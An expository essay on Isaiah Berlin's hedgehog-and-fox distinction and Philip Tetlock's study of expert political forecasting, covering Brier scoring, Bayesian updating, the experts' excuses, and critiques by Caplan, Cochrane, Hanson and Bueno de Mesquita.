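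Yet the questionnaire partly measures what people think, not just how they think. An expert loses five points for believing that we are close to "parsimonious explanations of politics", and gains four for believing that politics is inherently unpredictable. These are opinions about the world, which a person could reach in an open-minded or a dogmatic way. If politics were in fact simple, an expert who concluded this after patiently studying the evidence would still score closer to the hedgehog end.

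Gardner and Tetlock's version of the distinction also adds confidence. They describe hedgehogs as people who like to use one analytical tool in many fields and are more likely to call an event "certain" or "impossible". Hedgehogs say "moreover" more often than "however" when they explain a forecast. Foxes more often use words that change direction, such as "although" and "but", and are often happy to say "maybe". This resembles the grading of speeches that Tetlock described in 1984. Berlin's definition does not depend on how sure a person sounds, and his list of hedgehogs includes Pascal, who helped to found the mathematics of probability.

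Besides adding confidence to the distinction, Tetlock ranked the two types, with hedgehogs as the worse forecasters. Berlin did not rank them, and his hedgehogs include some of the greatest writers in Europe. Another commenter on Overcoming Bias observed that Tetlock's fox knows many "small" things, a word that appears in neither Archilochus nor Berlin, and thought that Berlin's foxes, such as Shakespeare and Goethe, were closer to polymaths than to people full of doubt. A further reader objected that calculus and the atomic hypothesis are not small ideas, and that a competent physicist uses many big ideas and knows when each applies. Such a physicist has no obvious place on the scale, because they have a fox's variety of ideas but might well believe that the world follows a few simple laws, and might dislike questions with many answers.

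Popular accounts have also shifted the distinction toward one between generalists and specialists. Levine, in *on hedgehogs and foxes*, describes Tetlock's foxes as "flexible and curious generalists" and his hedgehogs as specialists with deep expertise. But none of the 13 items on Tetlock's scale measures expertise, and Gardner and Tetlock say that qualifications did not separate the two groups. A specialist in Russian politics who doubts every theory of Russian politics, including her own, would be a fox on the scale.

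### Tolstoy on one axis and on two

Berlin described both how Tolstoy's mind worked and what Tolstoy thought the truth was like. Berlin could do this only because he let the two vary independently. The table has a row for each way of reasoning and a column for each belief about truth.

| | Believes that truth is one | Believes that truth is many |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasons by nature from one central idea** | Hegel | Wittgenstein, as Peter Hacker saw him |
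| **Reasons by nature from many particulars** | Tolstoy, as Berlin saw him | Pushkin |

Hegel and Pushkin each have a mind that suits their beliefs, while Wittgenstein and Tolstoy have minds that conflict with their beliefs, in opposite ways. Berlin may belong with Wittgenstein. Frost mentions commentators who think Berlin began as a fox and became a hedgehog whose one big idea was that there is no one big idea.

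The table also helps with a disagreement over Berlin's lists. Frost quotes the editor Norman Podhoretz, who would count Dostoevsky and Proust as foxes because he thought nobody could succeed as a novelist without a fox's qualities. Berlin counted Dostoevsky as a hedgehog because of his message. Both judgements could be right, in which case Dostoevsky belongs in the same cell as Tolstoy. But then the cell would hold any great novelist with a creed, and Tolstoy's predicament would be less unusual than Berlin made it seem, though how much he suffered from it would still set him apart.

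Tolstoy's place is less certain than the table suggests, because someone who had read only the essays in *War and Peace* would class him with Hegel as a hedgehog.

On Tetlock's scale he has to have a single score. It is possible to guess at some of it from what Berlin reports:

- He thought historians oversimplified and had no laws of history, so he would reject the statements that scholars exaggerate the world's complexity and that simple explanations of politics are near. That earns him 8 fox points.
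- The questionnaire defines a "clocklike" politics as one that would be perfectly predictable with adequate knowledge. Tolstoy believed exactly this, although he thought that nobody could ever have the knowledge, so he loses 4.
- The novelist could see how both sides in a conflict might be right, which is worth 5 points. The preacher wanted a single answer to every question, and that costs him 6.
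- If he placed himself by his ideal, he would call himself a hedgehog and lose another 7.

The sum is −4, or 10 if Tolstoy judged himself by his gift instead. Berlin's account gives too little guidance to score the other seven items, which are worth 24 points in total. On the items it does help with, Tolstoy comes out near the middle of the scale, where someone who answered by tossing a coin would also tend to land. The conflict that Berlin thought explained Tolstoy would look the same on the scale as having no strong tendency.

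### Which of Berlin's claims the data could test

Berlin suggested that the difference between hedgehogs and foxes is one of the deepest among writers and thinkers, and perhaps among human beings in general. Tetlock's questionnaire gives this a little support, because his experts' answers lined up along a main dimension. This was to be expected, since eight of the items came from an existing scale and had been designed to measure one trait. A questionnaire about a single difference also cannot show that it is deeper than others.

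Berlin's remark that Dostoevsky found his own message in Pushkin is easier to test in a general form. If hedgehogs tend to read their one idea into whatever they study, they should be slower than foxes to give up an idea when events contradict it. Researchers can check this by studying forecasters whose predictions are on record.

The answers Tetlock collected could also be used to partly test the split between nature and belief. A researcher could score the three items about the world separately from the eight on need for closure, and look for experts who are foxes on one set and hedgehogs on the other. If there are many, Tolstoy's combination is common. If they forecast better or worse than their combined score would suggest, the single scale misses something that matters for prediction. But these scores would not show whether a person suffers from the mismatch, as Berlin believed Tolstoy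 did.

Forecasting data cannot settle whether truth is one or many. Foxes would forecast better than hedgehogs if politics obeyed no single law, but also if it obeyed one that nobody had found, because every hedgehog would then be confidently applying the wrong law. Tolstoy, who believed such a law existed but ridiculed everyone who claimed to know it, would have expected the hedgehogs to do worse.

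## Tetlock's study of expert predictions

The hedgehogs did worse when Tetlock scored their predictions. He decided to test expert predictions after listening to eminent specialists discuss Soviet intentions and American policy. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), many of their forecasts contradicted one another, and no counterargument changed the specialists' minds. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that his first tournaments began in the mid-1980s, before Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader. WNYC Studios reported in *The Guessing Game*, a radio report on Tetlock's book, that the study ended in 2003.

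### How Tetlock collected the forecasts

Tetlock's 284 experts came from universities, government, think tanks, business and journalism. They typically had a doctorate and about twelve years of experience in their specialty. He asked each of them questions both within and outside their own field.

An expert usually saw three possible outcomes for each question and divided ten points among them by how likely each seemed, according to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. For economic growth, the outcomes might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25%. An expert who wrote 2, 5 and 3 was giving them probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports that most questions came due within one, three or five years.

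The experts were wary of taking part, and Tetlock had to promise them anonymity. He held no formal competition and announced no winners. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, concede that he had not designed the study to draw out people's best performance. Collins thinks many of the answers came off the top of the head. Low effort may explain the low scores overall, but it explains less well why specialists did no better than amateurs, since both answered the same survey with equally little at stake. Extra effort might still have helped the specialists more than the amateurs, because they had models and records to consult, and the study can't rule that out.

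Some reviewers thought the project misguided because political judgement is too subjective to measure. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the first chapter of his book, Tetlock partly agreed. Nobody can settle whether Truman was right to drop atomic bombs on Japan, because the answer depends on how soon Japan would have surrendered after a demonstration blast and on the moral weight given to American and Japanese lives. Even plain failures are open to dispute. When American forces did not find the expected weapons in Iraq after the 2003 invasion, some supporters of the invasion suggested that the weapons had gone to Syria, and others suggested that overestimating Saddam Hussein had been the right mistake to make.

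Tetlock asked many experts many questions and scored all the answers by the same rules, expecting the oddities of particular cases to cancel out. He measured how often the experts were right and also how they reasoned, including whether their beliefs were consistent and whether they revised them when the evidence changed.

### Two counts of the same forecasts

Published accounts disagree about the size of the study. Gardner and Tetlock write of some 28,000 predictions, and Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues of about 29,000, while *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* gives 82,361 probability estimates. These figures would be consistent if the largest counts every probability the experts wrote down, the smaller ones count the questions they answered, and most questions had three options. The 82,361 estimates would then represent about 27,450 answers, or 97 for each expert. WNYC Studios called the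 82,000 figures "predictions", which makes the study sound three times as large as it was.

Neither count is a good measure of how firmly the study supports the claim about foxes. When three probabilities must add up to one, the third follows from the other two. Experts who answered the same question also shared its outcome, so one surprise could raise or lower many scores at once. Most importantly, the claim compares people, and the study had 284 of them. That is a respectable sample for a correlation, but it leaves much more room for error than 82,361 would.

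### Experts and their rivals

A score means little without something to compare it with, so Tetlock set his experts against several rivals.

| Rival | Basis of the forecast | Accuracy beside the average expert |
|---|---|---|
| Equal odds (the "dart-throwing chimpanzee") | One third on each outcome | Slightly worse |
| Undergraduates at Berkeley | Their own judgement | Much worse |
| Professionals from other fields | Their own judgement | About the same |
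| Simple extrapolation | More of the same | Slightly better |
| Formal statistical models | Past values of several variables | Much better |

Equal odds are harder to beat than the joke about the chimpanzee suggests. Exactly one of the three outcomes happens each time, so a constant guess of one third is perfectly calibrated, like the daily 30% forecast of rain, and its Brier score is always 0.667. Collins cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who objected that Tetlock's questions helped the chimpanzee by leaving out absurd answers, such as economic growth of a million per cent. Experts would have looked better if some questions had included them. The undergraduates' results support Caplan, because they answered without an expert's background and did very badly. But extrapolation also needed no expertise, and the experts did not beat it.

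Some accounts make the experts sound worse than they were. Lehrer, a journalist who interviewed Tetlock, wrote that the pundits picked the right answer less than 33% of the time, which is worse than chance. Gardner and Tetlock put the average expert slightly above random guessing, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues deny that the study showed experts were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

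An expert can, however, pick the right answer more often than chance and still score worse than equal odds. Suppose she always puts 80% on her favourite of three outcomes and 10% on each of the others, and the favourite happens half the time. She scores 0.06 when she is right and 1.46 when she is wrong, for an average of 0.76, which is worse than the 0.667 she would get from equal odds. Putting 50% on the same favourites and 25% on each of the others would have averaged 0.625, which is better than equal odds.

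Extrapolation does well because most things in politics don't change much from one year to the next. If the status quo holds on 60% of questions, someone who always gives it 60% and each of two alternatives 20% averages 0.56 without following the news. Always giving the status quo 100% would average a worse 0.8, so the rule works only if the probabilities match how often each outcome occurs. The experts gave too much probability to change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report that the experts had trouble beating this kind of forecast on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

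The strongest models, called generalised autoregressive distributed lag models, beat the extrapolations and every group of people. They predict a quantity such as economic growth from its own recent values and those of related quantities. Gardner and Tetlock warn that such algorithms tend to "work well until they don't", citing Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 after relying on sophisticated models.

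### What expertise was worth

Specialists were about as accurate as professionals forecasting outside their own field. According to Steve LeCompte's review of Tetlock's book for the investment research site CXO Advisory, the specialists overestimated the chance of rare events more than the non-specialists did. The answer form may have contributed to the overestimates. If people kept to whole points out of ten, they had to enter a 3% risk as either 0% or 10%. But both groups used the same form, so it can't explain the difference between them.

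Gardner and Tetlock concluded that knowledge does little to improve political forecasting beyond about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*. They described the added benefit of a doctorate, a professorship or a Nobel Prize as "disconcertingly close to zero".

Bueno de Mesquita (2010), a political scientist who builds forecasting models, was surprised that anyone had expected experts to predict better. He argued that experts have accumulated an unusual number of facts about a subject, but nothing in their training teaches a reliable way to turn those facts into predictions. This explains their poor predictions but does not excuse their overconfidence, since they could have given cautious probabilities if they knew that forecasting was outside their training. Tetlock thinks political experts are very good at asking insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching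 options.

During the campaign over leaving the European Union, Michael Gove, a leading supporter of leaving, said Britain had had enough of experts and, according to Tetlock, cited the book as a reason for doubting them. In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock called this "a somewhat dangerous misreading". He had compared specialists with other highly educated professionals, with formulas and with students. The students, his nearest equivalent to the general public, did far worse than the experts. The study gives people a reason to consult statistical models, but no reason to prefer their own hunches to a specialist's judgment.

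### Foxes and hedgehogs

LeCompte reports that the people who did well on short-range questions also did well on long-range ones and on subjects outside their field. If history were a random walk, as the people Tetlock calls radical skeptics believe, some experts would still score better than others by luck, but the top scorers should change from one set of questions to the next. Some of the experts therefore had skill, and Tetlock looked for what they had in common.

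The best predictor of an expert's accuracy was their place on the scale from hedgehog to fox, rather than experience, political ideology or access to classified information. Moderates also did better than extremists, whether they were ranked from left to right, from realist to idealist or from optimist to pessimist. Because Tetlock checked several traits, one could have stood out by chance, so the result needed a test on new forecasters. He was not searching blindly, however, because he had already been studying the need for closure, the main component of the hedgehog-fox scale.

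Foxes scored better than hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination. According to Gardner and Tetlock, assigning equal odds to every outcome beat the hedgehogs "rather soundly", so a typical hedgehog's probabilities were worse than no opinion. The foxes beat equal odds and sometimes extrapolation, though not by a wide margin, and the formal models did much better than the foxes. If these comparisons refer to overall accuracy, Murphy's formula implies that miscalibration was larger than discrimination for the hedgehogs and smaller than discrimination for the foxes.

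The foxes' better discrimination matters because caution alone could have produced their better calibration. The imaginary expert above improved her score from 0.76 to 0.625 just by making less confident predictions, and her discrimination stayed the same. If foxes had only been more cautious than hedgehogs, they would have won on calibration and tied on discrimination. Their better discrimination suggests that they knew something about which events were coming.

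Much of the hedgehogs' deficit came from predicting too much change. Foxes more often expected the status quo or a small shift, which was a good bet on most questions. A critic could say that the study rewarded people who expect nothing to happen, and that such people would do badly in a revolution. Tetlock's period included the end of the Soviet Union, but even then most of the countries he asked about were not having a revolution in any given year. The objection is partly fair, but it would explain the whole result only if foxes gave the status quo about the same odds everywhere, and then they would have shown little discrimination.

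The hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions about their own specialties. LeCompte's review suggests two reasons: their accuracy fell the further they projected a rigid view of the world, and greater knowledge made them less flexible. The hedgehogs also misjudged their own record. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues report that experts with a high need for closure were especially likely to exaggerate how far they beat chance on these questions and to resist admitting mistakes.

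Confidence is especially harmful to accuracy at that range. At the Edge seminar in 2015, Tetlock said that hardly anyone does appreciably better than a dart-throwing chimpanzee on questions five years ahead. When forecasters can barely distinguish events that will happen from those that won't, moving a probability away from an event's usual frequency worsens calibration and gains nothing. Specialists with a strong theory have more reasons than anyone else to depart from that frequency.

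### Weighing rival theories

Tetlock proposed that foxes forecast better partly because their reasoning resembles pooling the predictions of several forecasters. A fox weighs considerations that point in different directions and settles on a figure in between. Collins notes that this agrees with earlier research, in which the average of a group's forecasts was usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts.

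The Brier score, on which lower is better, shows how mixing theories can help a forecaster. Suppose one theory implies a 90% chance that a government will fall and another implies 20%. An expert who takes the midpoint says 55%. If the government falls, the two theories score 0.02 and 1.28, an average of 0.65, while the midpoint scores 0.405. If it survives, the theories average 0.85 and the midpoint scores 0.605. The midpoint beats the average by 0.245 either way, and this advantage grows as the theories move further apart. The midpoint never beats the better theory, so a hedgehog whose one idea is correct will beat the fox, but someone who can't tell in advance which idea is correct does better to mix them.

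Most of Tetlock's experts did not mix. Asked for the chance of an event, they worked out how likely it was if their own view of the world was right and stopped there. Take an expert who is 80% sure of her theory that a ruling party is secure. Her theory gives the party a 10% chance of losing the next election, and the rival theory gives it 60%. Her forecast should allow for the possibility that she is wrong:

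0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20.

An expert who ignores the rival says 10%, although her own beliefs support 20%. Collins reports that both foxes and hedgehogs made this mistake, so it helps explain why experts in general were overconfident.

### Changing one's mind after a surprise

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, fixes how far the same expert should change her mind if the party loses. She started with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of her theory. The defeat was six times as likely on the rival theory, 60% against 10%, so she should divide her odds by six:

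(0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.10 ÷ 0.60) = 0.67.

Odds of 0.67 to 1 are a probability of 40%. She should lose half of her confidence, a drop of 40 points.

Tetlock used this calculation as a benchmark for how far experts should have revised their estimates after an outcome they had thought unlikely, given their own earlier probabilities. Foxes made about 59% of the required change and hedgehogs about 19%, figures that both Collins and LeCompte take from the book. In the example, a fox's estimate would fall by 24 points, to 56%, and a hedgehog's by 8, to 72%. The table adds a second surprise of the same kind.

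| | Confidence at the start | After one surprise | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Fox, moving 59% of the way | 80% | 56% | 34% |
| Hedgehog, moving 19% of the way | 80% | 72% | 64% |

After two failed forecasts, the fox has come to doubt the theory, though more slowly than she should have, while the hedgehog still thinks it is probably true. The example makes hedgehogs look better than they did in the study. It gives both experts the same initial confidence and uses group averages, but in some of Tetlock's exercises hedgehogs became more confident in a theory after it had failed.

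LeCompte reports that when the forecasts came true, hedgehogs moved their beliefs 80% of the required distance and foxes 60%. Foxes thus under-adjusted about equally whether they were right or wrong, but hedgehogs adjusted four times as readily when they were right.

This imbalance can make a person more confident without any net evidence. For example, two experts start out 50% confident in their theory. One event favours the theory by two to one, and then another counts against it by the same margin. Bayes' rule would return both experts to 50%. The fox makes 60% of the upward change that Bayes' rule calls for and 59% of the downward change, and so also ends at about 50%. The hedgehog rises to 63% and falls only to 60%. After a career of mixed results, a hedgehog could be nearly certain of the theory.

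Faulty memories made it even harder for experts to correct their theories. Many remembered giving higher probabilities to events that happened than they had actually given, and hedgehogs misremembered more than foxes. Someone who believes she half expected the ruling party to lose has little reason to revise her theory. She may also have an excuse, such as that the party almost won. All the experts checked evidence against their views more strictly than evidence for them, and hedgehogs did so more than foxes. Foxes reluctantly admitted this double standard, while hedgehogs defended it, arguing that challenges to established knowledge deserve extra scrutiny.

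It can be reasonable to keep trusting a theory after a surprise. An astronomer who hears that a planet has left its orbit should check the telescope first. Bayes' rule already allows for this, because an expert with good reason to trust her theory starts with higher odds and will still be fairly confident after one surprise. Tetlock measured the experts against odds they had stated themselves, so a hedgehog who thought one event should count for little could have said so beforehand by giving it a less extreme probability.

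It is hard to tell how much slow updating contributed to the hedgehogs' poor accuracy. Failing to learn from one election makes a later forecast worse only if the later question depends on the same theory, and Tetlock did not randomly assign people to revise their beliefs quickly or slowly. Closed-mindedness might have caused both the bad forecasts and the reluctance to revise them. Slow updating does explain why the hedgehogs were still overconfident after twelve years of experience.

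### Fame and accuracy

Overconfident forecasters were more prominent in the media, according to LeCompte's review. Tetlock called the relationship between good judgement and the qualities the media prize in pundits "perversely inverse".

Tetlock illustrated the media's preference for confident experts to Knowledge at Wharton with an imaginary choice between two television guests. One is convinced that fundamentalists will seize power in Saudi Arabia within a couple of years and has a gripping story about why. The other lists the sources of instability and the forces holding the country together, and concludes that probably not much will change. A producer will pick the first guest, who makes better television, although the second is more likely to be right because the status quo usually survives.

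The 2016 American presidential election shows how scoring penalizes confident forecasts that turn out wrong. Tetlock said that the very best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance and the most overconfident gave her 95% or 98%. When she lost, a 70% forecast scored 0.98 on the two-option Brier scale and a 98% forecast scored 1.92, close to the worst possible score of 2. To justify forecasts of 98%, a forecaster has to be right 49 times for every miss.

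Tetlock explains the correlation between fame and overconfidence by saying that producers and editors choose hedgehogs, and that experts who want attention learn to sound like them. The same correlation would appear if fame made people overconfident, or if people who are sure of themselves sought media attention. All of these may be true at once. The cause makes little difference to viewers, because famous forecasters are more overconfident on average either way.

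Tetlock saw a similar irony in science, where scientists value the persistence needed to find simple laws under a complicated surface. Hedgehogs have that persistence, but in politics it was associated with poor forecasts. Repeated experiments can show a scientist within months that her simple law is wrong, while a pundit with an equally simple law of politics may wait five years to find out, and by then the audience has usually forgotten the forecast. Viewers also can't look up the records of the commentators in Tetlock's study, because he had promised them anonymity.

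## The defence of hedgehogs and the weaknesses of foxes

When their confident forecasts proved wrong, both hedgehogs and foxes in Tetlock's study explained why the errors should not count, but hedgehogs relied on such explanations more heavily after serious mistakes. LeCompte lists seven of these explanations. Some experts blamed bad luck or an outside shock, some found fault with the logic of the test, and some declared politics hopelessly unpredictable. According to Collins, Tetlock remarked that people who had thought they were good forecasters at the start sounded like radical skeptics by the end.

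The hedgehogs' excuses may still be true, since forecasters do have bad luck and a rigid scoring rule might penalise boldness that deserves credit. Tetlock therefore changed the scoring in the hedgehogs' favour, one complaint at a time, to see whether they would catch up with the foxes.

### The experts' excuses

A common defence was that the predicted event almost happened. Tetlock tried giving partial credit for near misses, which helped hedgehogs more than foxes because hedgehogs had more misses. But LeCompte reports that only implausibly large credits closed the gap. To illustrate why, suppose a hedgehog gives a 90% chance that a province will vote to leave its country, a fox gives 40%, and the vote narrowly fails. On the two-option Brier scale, where lower is better, the hedgehog scores 1.62 and the fox 0.32. If the scorer counts the secession as 30% real, the hedgehog improves to 0.72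 and the fox to 0.02. They tie only if the scorer counts it as 65% real.

The experts also used the plea selectively. Collins notes that almost none of them were as lenient with rivals whose predictions had failed. A consistent rule would also take credit away from forecasters who were right by only a few thousand votes, but nobody seems to have proposed this.

Other experts said that the event they had predicted would still happen, and that they had only got the date wrong. A five-year limit is somewhat arbitrary, and an expert who expects a regime to fall scores as badly if it falls in the sixth year as if it never falls. But a forecaster can allow for doubt about timing by giving a lower probability. Someone who thinks a regime has a 10% chance of falling in any one year should say 41% for the next five years and 65% for the next ten. An expert who says 90% for five years is claiming to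 know roughly when the regime will fall, as well as that it will fall.

Some experts defend having overestimated a danger by saying "I made the right mistake", because underestimating it would have been worse. That concern is sensible, but it should affect the decision and not the forecast. If an unexpected attack would do twenty times as much harm as a needless precaution, the precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of attack is above about 5%. An expert who believes the chance is 10% can say so and still justify the precaution, and saying 60% only misinforms people who face different consequences. Tetlock also adjusted the scores for this defence, and the gap between hedgehogs and foxes remained. Caution does not explain all the errors either, since LeCompte reports that extreme optimists, who expected too much change for the better, lowered the hedgehogs' average along with the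 extreme pessimists.

Some hedgehogs rejected the time limits altogether, arguing that irreversible trends make the shape of the distant future clear even if particular events are hard to predict. This defence has some merit, because a gambler who can't predict one spin of a biased wheel can still predict roughly how a thousand spins will turn out. Tetlock replied that the hedgehogs were ideologically diverse and disagreed about the trends. Countries can't all be moving irreversibly toward both free markets and socialism, so only a few of the experts could be right, and the defence, if sound, would excuse only those few.

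The reply does not refute any particular theory. One of the rival hedgehogs may have found the real trend, and the group's poor average is weak evidence about that one person. But because the others are just as confident, a believer needs some reason beyond her own confidence to think she is the exception. Later events can supply one. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues returned to questions from 1988 and 1997 about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, which nobody could fully settle until 2022. They chose these slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasters a "sporting chance".

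Tetlock tried several other corrections:

- He gave extra credit for correct forecasts of 0% or 100%, which hedgehogs made more often than foxes. No reasonable bonus made up for the times they were wrong at those extremes.
- He adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. This helped both groups, so the hedgehogs did not catch up.
- He allowed for disputes over whether events had confirmed a forecast. Foxes disputed the results about as often as hedgehogs did.

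Some experts said accuracy had never been their aim, and one spoke of the need to "woo dumb-ass reporters who want glib sound bites". This motive had no apparent connection with accuracy or with an expert's place on the hedgehog-fox scale.

LeCompte also reports that hedgehogs were more likely than foxes to see the distant past as bound to happen and the recent past as full of accidents. Tolstoy had noticed that events look more necessary the longer ago they happened. But the recent past was also the period the hedgehogs had tried to forecast, so their belief in accidents could excuse their errors.

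### Were the questions too hard?

All these corrections rescore the same answers to the same questions, so they can't help if the questions were unfair. Bryan Caplan, the economist who said that Tetlock had made things too easy for the dart-throwing chimpanzee, argued in *Tackling Tetlock*, on the blog Bet On It, that Tetlock had also made things too hard for the experts. Each question had to pass what Tetlock called the "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. Caplan took "dumb" to mean dumb to a typical expert, and so thought the test removed questions on which a field had reached a solid consensus. He concluded that experts are overconfident about controversial matters, but that the study didn't show they were overconfident about their fields' core findings.

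The choice of questions can greatly change how experts compare with chance. Suppose experts average 0.66 on hard questions with three options, against 0.667 for a chimpanzee that gives each option equal odds. If a researcher adds an equal number of easy questions, and the experts put 98% on the right answer to each and 1% on each of the others, their average falls to 0.33. The chimpanzee's stays at 0.667, so the experts now appear far better than chance, though they know no more than before.

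Caplan's objection is a much weaker defence of hedgehogs. Foxes would answer the easy questions correctly too, so the average difference between the groups would shrink but their order would probably stay the same. People also consult experts mostly about matters in dispute. Caplan does show, however, that the study is a poor guide to the value of expertise in general. On Econlib in 2007 he added that even the Berkeley undergraduates, who had done so badly, were a fairly elite group.

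A reader who commented on that post complained about foxes instead, saying that they qualify their statements so heavily that they seem right only when one ignores the qualifications. This is a fair criticism of foxes who write newspaper opinion pieces. In Tetlock's study, however, the experts had to express their qualifications as numbers. A fox who hedged everything would have shown no discrimination, but the foxes discriminated better than the hedgehogs.

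### Cochrane's case for one big idea

Other critics thought that Tetlock had asked the wrong kind of question. In July 2011 the libertarian Cato Institute's online journal, Cato Unbound, ran an essay by Gardner and Tetlock on the poor record of expert prediction, with responses from three invited scholars. One response, *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (2011) by the finance professor John Cochrane, began by separating a theory's truth from its use in forecasting. If anyone knew that the stock market would rise tomorrow, buyers would push it up today, so a good theory of markets implies that nobody can forecast them. Similarly, depositors who knew of a bank run tomorrow would run today. A hedgehog with a correct theory could therefore get a poor score on questions like these.

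Cochrane then distinguished unconditional forecasts from conditional ones, which in economics usually concern the effect of a policy. A forecaster can make unconditional forecasts from past correlations, without understanding causes. The slope of the yield curve, which compares long-term with short-term interest rates, is a good signal of recessions. But changing the slope will not change the recession, just as "forcing the weather forecaster to lie will not produce a sunny weekend". Most economists, Cochrane wrote, spend their time on conditional questions, such as how much revenue a tax would raise. Asking them about next quarter's unemployment is about as useful as asking a physicist who studies tornadoes whether it will rain at the weekend.

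He thought the habits of a hedgehog help in conditional forecasting. In his view, an economist should rely on one tool, basic supply and demand, and a few principles, such as the tendency of policies to have unintended consequences. He argued that people who mix economic, sociological, Marxist and other perspectives end up "hopelessly muddled", and that policy debates contain so much detail that only a simple picture lets people see the main effect.

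Cochrane's chief example was the American free-market economist Milton Friedman and his presidential address to the American Economic Association, published in 1968. Many economists then believed that a government could keep unemployment low by accepting more inflation. Friedman reasoned that this works only while inflation takes people by surprise. Once workers and firms expect it, they build it into wages and prices, and unemployment goes back up while inflation stays high. In the 1970s the United States did have high inflation and high unemployment together. Cochrane wrote that Friedman got this right from "one intellectual foundation", ignoring the big computer models and statistical correlations of the time.

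Friedman's forecast is impressive, but Cochrane chose it because it succeeded. Other economists have reasoned from a single foundation and been wrong, and the example doesn't show how many. The oil price also rose sharply in 1973, which makes it harder to say how much of the trouble Friedman's mechanism caused. Cochrane's good hedgehogs are also modest in a way that Tetlock's were not. Friedman issued no quarterly inflation forecasts and opposed attempts to fine-tune the economy, because he thought nobody knew enough to do it. He might have scored partly as a fox on a questionnaire about habits of mind.

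Cochrane admitted that economists know the direction of a policy's effects much better than the size. Sometimes they dispute even the direction, as with the effect of minimum wages on jobs.

### Testing what would have happened

The economist Robin Hanson, who had also responded to Gardner and Tetlock, wanted Cochrane's claim tested. In *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011), he called it "a bit suspicious" that neither Cochrane nor Bueno de Mesquita, the third respondent, had offered to help design better studies or take part in one. He argued that researchers can test conditional forecasts by scoring only those whose conditions came true. The drawback is that this requires more forecasts. If one proposed policy in ten becomes law, a researcher needs ten times as many forecasts to get the same number of scores.

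Hanson's method would test part of Cochrane's claim, but not the most important part. Suppose an economist forecasts growth of 2% with a stimulus and 0.5% without it, implying an effect of 1.5 points. The government passes the stimulus and growth is 1%. Perhaps the stimulus added only half a point, or perhaps it added the full 1.5 points to an economy that would otherwise have shrunk by 0.5%. The 2% forecast gets the same score either way, and nobody can observe the economy without the stimulus. Experiments and comparisons between similar places with and without a policy can help, but a tournament alone cannot show which explanation is right.

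Gardner and Tetlock replied to all three critics in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011). They saw potential merit in Cochrane's hypothesis and agreed that someone should test it, but called it "very hard to test" because governments rarely adopt a policy exactly as a forecaster imagined it. When the expected result fails to appear, the forecaster can insist that the real policy was too small, too late or too different, as experts in Tetlock's study had often done.

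They also gave two reasons to doubt the hypothesis. The first was that experts seem no better at predicting changes of policy or regime, which are the usual conditions in such forecasts, than at predicting economic or military outcomes. This doesn't answer Cochrane, who claimed to know what a stimulus would do, not whether Congress would pass one. The second was that people judge combinations of events badly. Even very smart forecasters sometimes rate mass drowning in California caused by a dam collapse as more likely than mass drowning there from any cause, which is impossible.

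That error is real, but Cochrane's question was about conditional forecasts. If a policy has a 30% chance of passing and a 60% chance of working once it passes, the chance of both is 18%. An economist may estimate the 60% well and the 18% badly. Gardner and Tetlock also supported this second reason with a chapter of Tetlock's book about forecasters who imagine detailed scenarios, but foxes did worst in those exercises. Their more persuasive answer was that anyone can find examples of insightful hedgehogs, but hedgehogs have not done well so far when somebody has kept systematic score. Nobody had kept such a score for conditional forecasts, so Cochrane's claim was neither confirmed nor refuted.

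Gardner and Tetlock thought a more plausible defence was that hedgehogs hit more "grand slam homeruns". When something really surprising happens, some hedgehog has usually predicted it. Suppose that five crises occur in a hundred cases. A hedgehog warns of thirty and catches four, while a fox warns of five and catches two. The hedgehog is the more useful adviser if each crisis that a warning averts would have cost more than 12.5 times as much as responding to an alarm. Whether catching more crises is worth the extra false alarms depends on the stakes, and Gardner and Tetlock called it a value judgment.

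This defence has two problems. A fox's probabilities can serve the same purpose if the listener agrees to act at 10% instead of waiting for 50%. Also, if enough hedgehogs make extreme predictions in every direction, one of them will be right about each surprise even if none of them has any skill. LeCompte reports that hedgehogs were wrong more often than right when they were boldest.

### Many experts and one model

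Bueno de Mesquita, the political scientist who had not expected experts to predict well, objected to the choice between the two animals. In *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* (2011), he described a method that combines them. He begins as a fox, by asking a wide variety of experts for facts:

- who wants to influence a decision
- what outcome each of them now favours
- how much attention each gives the issue
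- how flexible each is
- how much influence each could exert

He does not ask the experts to predict the outcome. He then works as a hedgehog, entering their answers to his other questions into a single model based on game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. The model calculates how the parties will respond to one another and gives a probability distribution over the possible outcomes.

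Bueno de Mesquita preferred game theory because people adapt to one another's predictions, and he knew of no other method that forces the forecaster to deal with this. As an example, he cited telling an investment group in May 2010 that the regime of Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, faced replacement in the coming year, especially by the Muslim Brotherhood. Mubarak resigned nine months later, though a council of generals took over at first. Bueno de Mesquita also wrote that the CIA and others say methods like his are right about 90% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a simple method would have been right on the same questions.

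Hanson complained that foxes had never had an open chance to match these results. Bueno de Mesquita answered in Cato Unbound that he had published forecasts in journals before anyone knew the outcome, had put his model online for other scholars, and had won a 2003 competition run by an American defence agency. The contest tested about six quantitative methods on the same questions about al Qaeda's tactics and targets over two years. Hanson praised him for taking part but was not satisfied, since the methods tested were probably all hedgehogs'.

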